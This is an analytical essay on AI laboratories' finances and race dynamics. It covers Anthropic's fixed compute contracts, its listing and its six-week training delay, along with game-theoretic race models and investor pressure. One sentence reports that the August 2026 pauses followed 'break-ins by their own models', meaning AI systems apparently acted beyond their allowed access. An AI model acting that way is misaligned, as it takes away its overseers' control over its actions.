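Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of the company's own costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that if it grows more slowly than it expects, it could run short of cash and be at greater risk of defaulting on its loans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory has revenue of 100, pays 70 for computing power and spends 20 on everything else, for a profit of 10. If revenue falls by 15 per cent and the computing bill is fixed, the laboratory loses 5. If it could cut its computing bill by the same 15 per cent, it would still make a profit of 5.5. With fixed contracts, any correction that slows sales reduces profit by a much larger percentage than revenue.

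Anthropic can afford a small correction. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Even without any revenue, it could cover payments at that rate for nearly two years. By the end of June investors had put in $141.1 billion, most of which Anthropic had not spent. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 came mainly from an accounting adjustment, because the company's rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

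The bills will get larger, however. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year. To pay these bills from sales, Anthropic has to keep growing, but its quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Growth at the third-quarter rate would be more than enough, but no company can expect to keep that up for long.

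Buying computing power in advance also makes it harder to change direction. Anthropic says that it buys much of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much it will need before it knows which models it will be training. If it decided to change course in late 2026, it would already have paid for, or promised to pay for, most of the computing power it would use in 2027.

### OpenAI's plans and cash needs

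OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders know less about how much of its planned spending it could avoid. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. The different periods explain some of the gap, but the larger figure may also include spending that was planned but not contracted, which would be far easier to cut.

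By early 2026 OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft and $138 billion from Amazon over several years. It has also joined SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX in Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it took in through 2029. That forecast predates OpenAI's rapid growth in 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

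OpenAI raised $122 billion in a funding round completed in March 2026. Amazon promised $50 billion of that, but would pay $35 billion of its share only once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Amazon will similarly lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three parts, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic slowed its expansion, it could lose access to some of this money just when lower sales made the money more useful.

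A laboratory that must soon raise more money has to persuade new investors that its direction is right. If it discovers a mistake just before a funding round, it can hide the mistake, explain it or postpone the round. Anthropic's cash gives it more freedom to explain the mistake or postpone the round. OpenAI's position is harder to judge, because its cash balance and the terms of its contracts are mostly private.

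### The cost of a six-week delay

Anthropic's postponed pre-training run illustrates how fixed bills affect a correction. The SpaceXAI contract costs $3.1 billion a month, which is $37.2 billion a year or about $715 million a week. Six weeks cost about $4.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not a training run starts. The actual bill for the weeks after mid-November is probably somewhat lower, because different fees apply until SpaceXAI has delivered everything.

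Anthropic couldn't have saved this $4.3 billion by cancelling. The contract's initial periods end in January and March 2027, and the 90 days' notice would then cost about another $9 billion at the full rate. Still, $4.3 billion is only about 3 per cent of what the company had in cash and short-term investments, and the delay costs that much only if the chips stand idle.

Anthropic could use the chips from a postponed training run to serve customers. It treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says that customers want more of it than the company can supply. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing power, with at most 27 per cent going to serving customers and at least 66 per cent to training, research and internal use. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. Even if extra capacity earned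 only a quarter of that average, the chips would bring in more than they cost.

Safety researchers or a team testing another training method could use the same chips. Computing contracts therefore constrain a laboratory's spending more than its research direction. OpenAI and its rivals turned to reasoning models without replacing their data centres, and Anthropic could change its main training method several times before its contract with Amazon expires.

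The laboratory may still not use its spare capacity for the work a correction needs. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while a new safety method may bring in none. Customers who depend on the extra capacity will also object when the laboratory wants it back. As with Intel's factories, the outcome depends on how managers rank competing uses, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power among them.

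### When contracts do fix the direction

The argument that chips are flexible fails if a new approach needs different hardware. Nearly half of Anthropic's total commitments are for Google's TPUs, chips designed for the large matrix multiplications on which neural networks rely. They would probably suit LeCun's approach, but would work much less well for a program that reasons by following many branches of logic. Nvidia's chips are more versatile, but Tom's Hardware notes that most of Anthropic's Nvidia contracts are among the easiest to leave, so its firmest commitments are for some of its most specialised equipment.

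A new approach could also run well on the old chips and earn nothing for years. Anthropic's savings at the end of September, plus about $66 billion from its share offering, come to roughly $198 billion. If its existing products stopped earning money and the five largest deals cost the estimated $103 billion a year, this money would last just under two years. Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal would reduce the annual bill to about $66 billion, and the money would last three years. These estimates leave out salaries and the smaller contracts, although the early bills would be lower while suppliers were still delivering the chips.

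Three years may be too short, since OpenAI took more than four years to get from its first GPT to ChatGPT. It could wait because its bills were small by today's standards. A laboratory with Anthropic's contracts would need to keep selling its old models while it developed the new approach.

That is possible if the old approach has merely stopped improving, though the sales may not last. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If the old models are dangerous to use, the laboratory has to withdraw the products that bring in its revenue, so a fixed contract discourages the correction that would matter most to outsiders.

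A laboratory in this position might rent its capacity to others, if its contracts allowed it. SpaceX built its Colossus data centres to train Grok and now rents much of their computing power to Anthropic. But renting works best when only one company has changed direction. *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) makes a similar argument about company assets. The natural buyers of specialised equipment are firms in the same industry, and whatever forces one of them to sell has often hurt the others too. If every laboratory learned in the same month that large language models were a dead end, few companies would want to rent the chips they no longer needed.

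Suppliers would suffer as well, and some of them own part of the laboratories. Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, resell its models and build competing ones. In the first half of 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The suppliers might agree to easier terms to protect their investments, but might also resist a change that left them with unused data centres.

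### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Before the offering, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that did not adopt them. According to finanzen.ch's *Warten auf Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), the effect of a slower pace of new models would be a main topic when the company met potential investors in September. Anyone who bought shares in November had therefore been warned that safety work might slow Anthropic's progress.

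These warnings make a later correction easier to defend. Shareholders who sue a company after its share price falls usually argue that it misled them, which is harder to argue when the filing disclosed the risk. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose as well as shareholders' financial interests.

thezvi reads the filing less favourably. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, it would accept embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pre-training with no such agreement in place. thezvi's reading still holds if six weeks is too short to count as slowing down. Otherwise Anthropic did more than it had led investors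 to expect.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may fall behind. Anthropic also warned in the filing that insurers, perhaps even all of them together, might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A listing above $1 trillion gives shareholders more to lose than the owners of a small laboratory have, which makes s in the decision rule larger, but only for accidents that the company could pay for.

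### The offering and the share price

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. Two days earlier, it had estimated a price between $70 and $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors were evidently willing to pay more than the company had expected, although it had warned them about the risks of slower development.

How much the company raised is less clear. It planned to sell about 801 million of its own shares, which at $83 would bring in about $66.5 billion before fees. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) reports more than $100 billion. The higher figure may include extra shares and private purchases. Google, for example, had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price.

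The shares began badly, falling as low as $73.85 on 25 November. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay to pre-training, they closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent from $91.88 the previous trading day. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) cites an estimate that the company's market value rose by about $190 billion that day, to nearly $1.42 trillion.

Investors may have welcomed the delay as a sign that Anthropic would be better placed if governments imposed stricter rules. But on the same day the shares joined a set of MSCI's global stock indices, which obliged funds that track those indices to buy them. There was also speculation that day that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and there were reports that Anthropic would soon announce something about the security of encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most. The next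 day the shares fell by about 2 per cent in European trading.

The delay does not seem to have frightened investors enough to outweigh the good news, but this doesn't show that they would tolerate a longer one. The shares had risen 44 per cent in three trading days from their lowest point, and movements that large could easily have hidden a moderate loss from the delay. Anthropic had also promised a delay of only six weeks, during which its existing models would go on earning money.

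OpenAI's experience in September supports the same conclusion. The day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, almost two-thirds above March's $852 billion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Investors had not yet paid that price, but OpenAI evidently did not think that shelving one model had ruined its chances of getting it. Altman had called a public listing in 2026 "ill-advised", and OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received other companies' listings.

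Slower growth seems to worry investors more than short pauses do. Yeni Şafak reported in October that Anthropic's expected value had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion, and linked the fall to slowing sales and falling prices. A slower pace of new models was already due to come up in the company's talks with investors in September, so worries about it may have contributed, but the reported concerns were about customers and competition.

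### Research on earnings targets and public listings

Listed companies must report results every quarter, and investors compare those results with forecasts. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at American public companies, and interviewed 20 more. About 80 per cent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising or maintenance if their company was about to miss an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value.

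About 78 per cent of the executives would also give up value to keep earnings smooth, although most of these would accept only a small sacrifice and 2 per cent a large one. These are answers to hypothetical questions, so they don't show how often managers behave this way. But executives have little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad, so the true figures could be higher.

Pressure to meet earnings targets could encourage a laboratory to pause training. Training is a large part of Anthropic's research spending, and postponing a run frees chips to serve paying customers, so a pause may improve the next quarter's results even though it threatens later sales. The work most at risk from this pressure is research that neither produces the next model nor serves customers, such as a safety method that will take years or a small team working on an alternative to language models.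 A chief financial officer could cut such a team without anyone outside the laboratory noticing, and the laboratory would then have nothing to switch to if its main approach failed.

Earnings pressure may also be weaker at a company that investors value mainly for its growth. Anthropic reported an operating loss when it listed, yet its shares were rising within two weeks. A drop in revenue growth would put more pressure on the company, which might lead it to release new models sooner.

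Shai Bernstein studied longer-term effects in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He compared American companies that filed for a public offering between 1985 and 2003 and completed it with others that filed and then withdrew. A simple comparison of public and private companies would have been misleading, because a company may choose to list just after its best invention, when its results would have declined anyway. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they file, and the market's movements are close to random from any one company's point of view. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to separate the effect of going public from the companies' own prospects.

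He found that going public made a company's later patents less influential. Over the following five years, other inventors cited them about 40 per cent less often than they would have if the company had stayed private, although it produced about as many patents. Inventors were more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less original work. Newly public companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, often by acquiring other firms.

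On this evidence, listing might make a laboratory less likely to develop its own alternative to a mistaken approach, but more able to buy one. A company worth $1.4 trillion could acquire most AI start-ups with a small fraction of its shares. This would help only if someone else had funded and developed the alternative and was willing to sell.

Neither study fits Anthropic perfectly. The companies Bernstein studied were much smaller, and patent counts do not capture most of what AI researchers do. His results also suggest that the effect was weaker where the chief executive chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. Anthropic's founders have a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so dissatisfied investors could sell their shares but could not easily replace the founders.

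### Meta's investors in 2022

Investors can also push a company to correct a mistake that its leaders are reluctant to admit. In 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and committed to the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost about $10 billion that year and nearly $14 billion the next, while growth in the company's advertising business stalled.

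On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter to Zuckerberg. He asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least a fifth, cut annual capital spending by at least $5 billion and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later, Meta reported a fall in profit and forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

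On 9 November 2022 Meta announced that it would cut more than 11,000 jobs, about 13 per cent of its staff. In February 2023 it lowered its forecast for capital spending to $30–33 billion, and it eventually spent about $28 billion. It had also switched to a cheaper data-centre design that could handle AI work as well as its other services. Abandoning some of the earlier data-centre projects contributed to a charge of about $1.3 billion in 2022. Meta's shares rose by more than 20 per cent after the February announcement and almost tripled over 2023.

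The fall in Meta's share price probably mattered more than Gerstner, who owned a tiny part of the company while Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes. Meta pays many employees partly in shares, so a low price makes it harder to keep them. Zuckerberg's own fortune was also in Meta shares. For these reasons, a founder whom investors cannot remove may still want to satisfy them.

However, Meta corrected its spending much more than its direction. It ignored the request to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Reality Labs lost about $16 billion in 2023 and more in each of the next two years, reaching $19 billion in 2025. Meta did not begin substantial cuts to the division's staff until January 2026, more than three years after the letter. Once the advertising business had recovered, its revenue could fund the disputed project, and investors mostly stopped complaining.

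Pressure from investors would probably help a laboratory abandon an approach that had stopped producing better models, because the failure would eventually hurt its sales. A dangerous approach that sold well would face no such pressure until an accident, a lawsuit or a new law reduced its profits. In 2022, investors objected to the cost of the metaverse, but few would have written to Zuckerberg if it had been harmful and profitable.

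Index funds may have wider interests, since they own shares in most large companies. In the decision rule, the lone laboratory continues partly because it would lose F to its rivals. A fund that owned all the rivals equally would recover that loss through its other shares. With the earlier numbers, changing course would save the fund an expected 6 and cost it 5, so it would prefer the laboratory to do so. The fund would also bear some of the damage that an AI accident did to other businesses.

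In practice, the loss would only partly cancel out, because OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded and each fund owns different amounts of the other laboratories. Index funds also charge very low fees and rarely spend much on studying one company's technical plans. If a fund concluded that Anthropic had chosen a dangerous training method, it couldn't sell the shares while they remained in the index, and the founders could outvote it on most matters.

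## How rivals raise the cost of changing course

The people who run a laboratory have to consider what it loses to rivals, which a fund that owns every laboratory can ignore. This loss is F in the decision rule. In the earlier example, F was 4, which was enough to stop a laboratory from correcting an error it had recognised. In practice, F depends on how close the rivals are and how much a laboratory gains by finishing first.

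### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of such a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

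The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 after any disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5.

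1. The stronger team tries a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1. The weaker team can beat that with any safety below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to it, while losing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it cuts its precautions and wins.
2. The stronger team expects this and lowers its safety to 0.6, for a score of 0.3. The weaker team could now win only with safety below 0.3. Losing is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by competing.
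3. The stronger team wins with a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Without a rival it would have chosen complete safety.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, reducing the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.2.

The result is different if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the reduction divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ / (e × n).

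The third possibility is that each team knows only its own capability, x. It then chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. With µ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
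| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the risk, and more teams usually do. More teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Frontier laboratories are closer to the opposite condition, because they publish test scores with each release and outside firms soon rank them. The model covers what teams know about each other's capability but not about each other's safety, so it does not show that all openness is dangerous.

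Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technical approaches where a team gains little by taking risks (a high µ). But a laboratory usually inherits its approach and, as earlier sections described, may find it hard to leave.

### Why more firms make the race riskier

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give a similar warning about the number of competitors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their newer model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

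They also find a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300, and is otherwise worth 100 to the firm that builds it. That firm can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, while a firm that stays out can expect −0.4 × 300 = −120. If nobody builds AGI, every firm gets 0. A firm is therefore better off building AGI than letting a rival build it, even though every firm would be better off if nobody did.

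Tan reaches a related result for two competing sides, because a shared catastrophe cancels out when either side compares moving now with waiting.

According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money for each firm always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, richer firms can afford more safety as well as more speed. Above it, extra money makes catastrophe more likely. A large share offering like Anthropic's could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing.

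### When a promise of caution helps the firm that makes it

A firm can gain by committing to a slower, safer path if its rivals believe the commitment. UChicago Harris (2026), describing its own researchers' work, explains that competitors should then slow down too, and that every firm can end up better off.

The earlier two-team case shows how one team's caution can affect its rival, though the cautious team is worse off as a result. The table assumes that the stronger team commits to a safety level before the weaker one responds.

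| Stronger team's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Stronger team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Stronger team | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Weaker team | Just under 0.5 | About 0.25 |
| 1 | Weaker team | Just under 0.7 | About 0.35 |

If the stronger team promises complete safety, the outcome is safer because the weaker team can win without hurrying so much. A promise of only 0.8 safety makes the outcome more dangerous, since the weaker team wins and takes more risk than the stronger team would have. The stronger team loses in both cases because the highest score always wins. In the newer model, speed improves a firm's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, so a cautious firm may still finish first. A safety commitment is therefore more likely to benefit the firm that makes it when the race is uncertain.

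Each of these results depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies:

- **One winner.** If only one team can win, a small gain in speed can bring the whole prize. If several companies can sell similar models, a slower one loses some customers but keeps the rest, and an extra competitor adds less pressure.
- **A large prize for being first.** The larger the prize, the more safety a firm will give up for speed. With a small prize, the firms in the newer model would have little reason to race.
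- **Harm that falls on everyone.** This is why firms race towards something they expect to harm them. If a firm could avoid the harm by staying out, it would leave. Shared harm also gives a cautious firm more to gain when its rivals slow down.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Journalists often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In such a dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that people who favour racing see the payoffs this way, but argues that they overestimate the gains and ignore how racing provokes opponents. An online essay from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the comparison and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the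 chance of doom.

Those estimates can change which kind of game the laboratories are playing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories compete for a prize of 100. If only one races, it is certain to win; otherwise each is equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both go slowly, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize and leaves each laboratory with a loss of either 100 or 300. The table gives one laboratory's expected payoff.

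| This laboratory | Its rival | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Races | Slow | 60 | 20 |
| Slow | Races | −20 | −60 |
| Races | Races | 5 | −55 |

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does, so someone would have to enforce any agreement to slow down. If it counts as a loss of 300, a laboratory prefers to go slowly as long as its rival does too, so the two need only enough evidence to trust each other. Altman told reporters that pacing development is "in everyone's interest", which is consistent with either case, but executives who say they would gladly slow down if others did are describing the second case.

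### How much of a lead six weeks uses up

According to the Associated Press, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to 46 per cent of a three-month lead, 35 per cent of a four-month lead, 23 per cent of a six-month lead and 12 per cent of a one-year lead. Amodei was describing the upper end of the range, so most leads are probably shorter and six weeks is a larger share of them.

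The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei added in a footnote that smaller-scale work would continue and recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. But METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in a twelve-week delay the year before.

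The gap with China is harder to measure. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Amodei compared a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models 7 to 10 months older. Anthropic has described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, but says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Anthropic has an interest in these estimates because a narrow lead strengthens its case for restricting chip exports to China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

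Anthropic may have had little lead when it announced the delay. Google had released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. HeadTopics' *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* reports that it scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of coding agents, at roughly half the cost per task. In the race model, a leader with such a small lead takes hardly any precautions unless enmity is very low. Anthropic postponed its training run anyway. Perhaps its leaders do not expect the first company to finish to take everything, or perhaps they think six weeks will not decide which company finishes first.

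### What OpenAI and Anthropic lost around their pauses

OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after its August pause, and its reported revenue was rising quickly that month. There seem to be no reliable public figures on customers who left OpenAI because of its pauses. Outsiders also cannot know what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned if the company had released it in October as planned.

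Axios reports that Anthropic's product teams stopped developing new features in the summer, and that each team reassigned to security had to meet certain criteria before returning to its old job. But Anthropic continued to release models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the software blog Tech Trenches.

Google was meanwhile releasing models faster, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The clearest sign that customers moved comes from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to hundreds of models. On 29 November, its users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of their combined spending on the two companies,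 according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

Amodei announced the delay the next day, so the announcement can't have caused the change. Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its October filing, but a developer choosing a model in November had little reason to care, because the postponed model would have needed months of training and testing before anyone could use it. If the delay costs Anthropic sales, most of the loss will come in 2027.

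Price and speed explain the move to Google better. Neon cost 25 per cent less than Opus 5.5, and HeadTopics cites an analysis of 14 days of use in which Neon was about 30 per cent faster at tasks that involved editing code. The same users found that Opus 5.5 checked its work more carefully, so some planned with Neon and finished with Opus.

Anthropic's hold on general releases is more likely than the training delay to have lost it customers in 2026. Tech Trenches describes Anthropic holding back some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Any effect by the end of November was probably small, because Anthropic had released two models three weeks before the announcement. Nobody has separated that effect from the effect of Google's prices.

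OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* warns that many companies buy directly from the laboratories or through large cloud services. OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so its users probably switch more readily than a bank that has built its software around one model. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic was still well ahead among large companies, with 55 per cent of their spending on access to models through programming interfaces, compared with Google's 9 per cent.

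Google's own figures don't show whether it won customers from Anthropic either. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Neon had processed more than 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) within two weeks, and that subscriptions to Google's most expensive AI plan had more than doubled since the launch of Gemini 4. But NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* notes that Google did not publish the number of subscribers, and that a token count doesn't show how many customers there are. Even if all those customers were new, they might not have come from Anthropic.

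Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back for longer, withholding its Claude Mythos model from general release between February and June. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Yet its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, most of which fell within that period. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but Anthropic could still increase its sales without its best model because customers wanted its other models.

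### Whether a laboratory can slow down alone

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, saying that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026), and both companies endorsed the petition. The signatories are among the people who know this pressure best, though some of them also decide how their companies respond to it.

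The signatories' own companies slowed down within months of the petition without any agreement, so the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone is wrong if taken literally. But nothing in 2026 disproves the narrower claim that no laboratory can do so for long. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a company that released nothing for a year would be selling products its customers were already leaving.

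Ordering even a short delay can be difficult. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, and after almost a week his staff concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared. He later called the decision to delay "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg article.

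Rivals' successes also push companies to speed up. OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google launched Gemini 3 in late 2025. Amodei said then that Anthropic did not need one, partly because it sold mainly to businesses and focused on work such as coding (Tech Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google*, 2025). Google designed Gemini 4 Neon for much the same work, so Anthropic is now less protected from this pressure.

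American officials see China as the rival that matters. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. In the race model, this view corresponds to an enmity close to 1. His argument is strongest against a long American pause while China's laboratories continue.

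Competition is a much weaker argument against short delays and ordinary precautions than against long delays. Six weeks would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, and a company could accept that once or twice but not every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion would not make the United States lose its lead. Those rules mostly required large companies to disclose information, which takes far less time than postponing a training run. thezvi adds that the United States has other ways to slow China down.

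### Whether rivals copy caution

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can lead its competitors to be more careful too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes one way this works in the second part of his essay on pacing. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

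The best example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that other companies followed within a few months. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* confirms that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. They may have had their own reasons for doing so.

OpenAI also quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November 2026. But thezvi reports that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

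There is much less evidence that rivals copy delays. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that it was probably the right decision, but "not totally clear-cut". OpenAI and Anthropic were each responding to break-ins by their own models when they paused in August 2026, though those pauses look more like imitation. No rival was known to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay by early December, but rivals had had only a few days to do so.

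This pattern makes sense because laboratories can adopt a safety policy or promise to admit evaluators without delaying the next model, whereas postponing a training run always delays it. Competition for staff and reputation can therefore spread precautions that don't delay models, even when competition for customers prevents those that do.

Rivals also have little reason to treat Anthropic's delay as a credible commitment. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished. It accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in the share-offering documents would carry legal risk. But a company that expects its rival to return to full speed in January would gain little by slowing down too.

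thezvi's main objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, so it also encourages others to build more powerful AI. Amodei admits this tension, and says his approach works less well from behind but still works to some extent. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the safety practices that spread do more good than the faster pace does harm. Amodei thinks they do. thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so for him the exchange is a bad one.

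### Whether being first is worth so much

So far, early leads in AI have not lasted, which fits a market with several winners better than a winner-take-all race. OpenAI released ChatGPT months before Anthropic sold a chatbot, but four years later the stock market valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. Rivals also reproduced OpenAI's reasoning models within six months.

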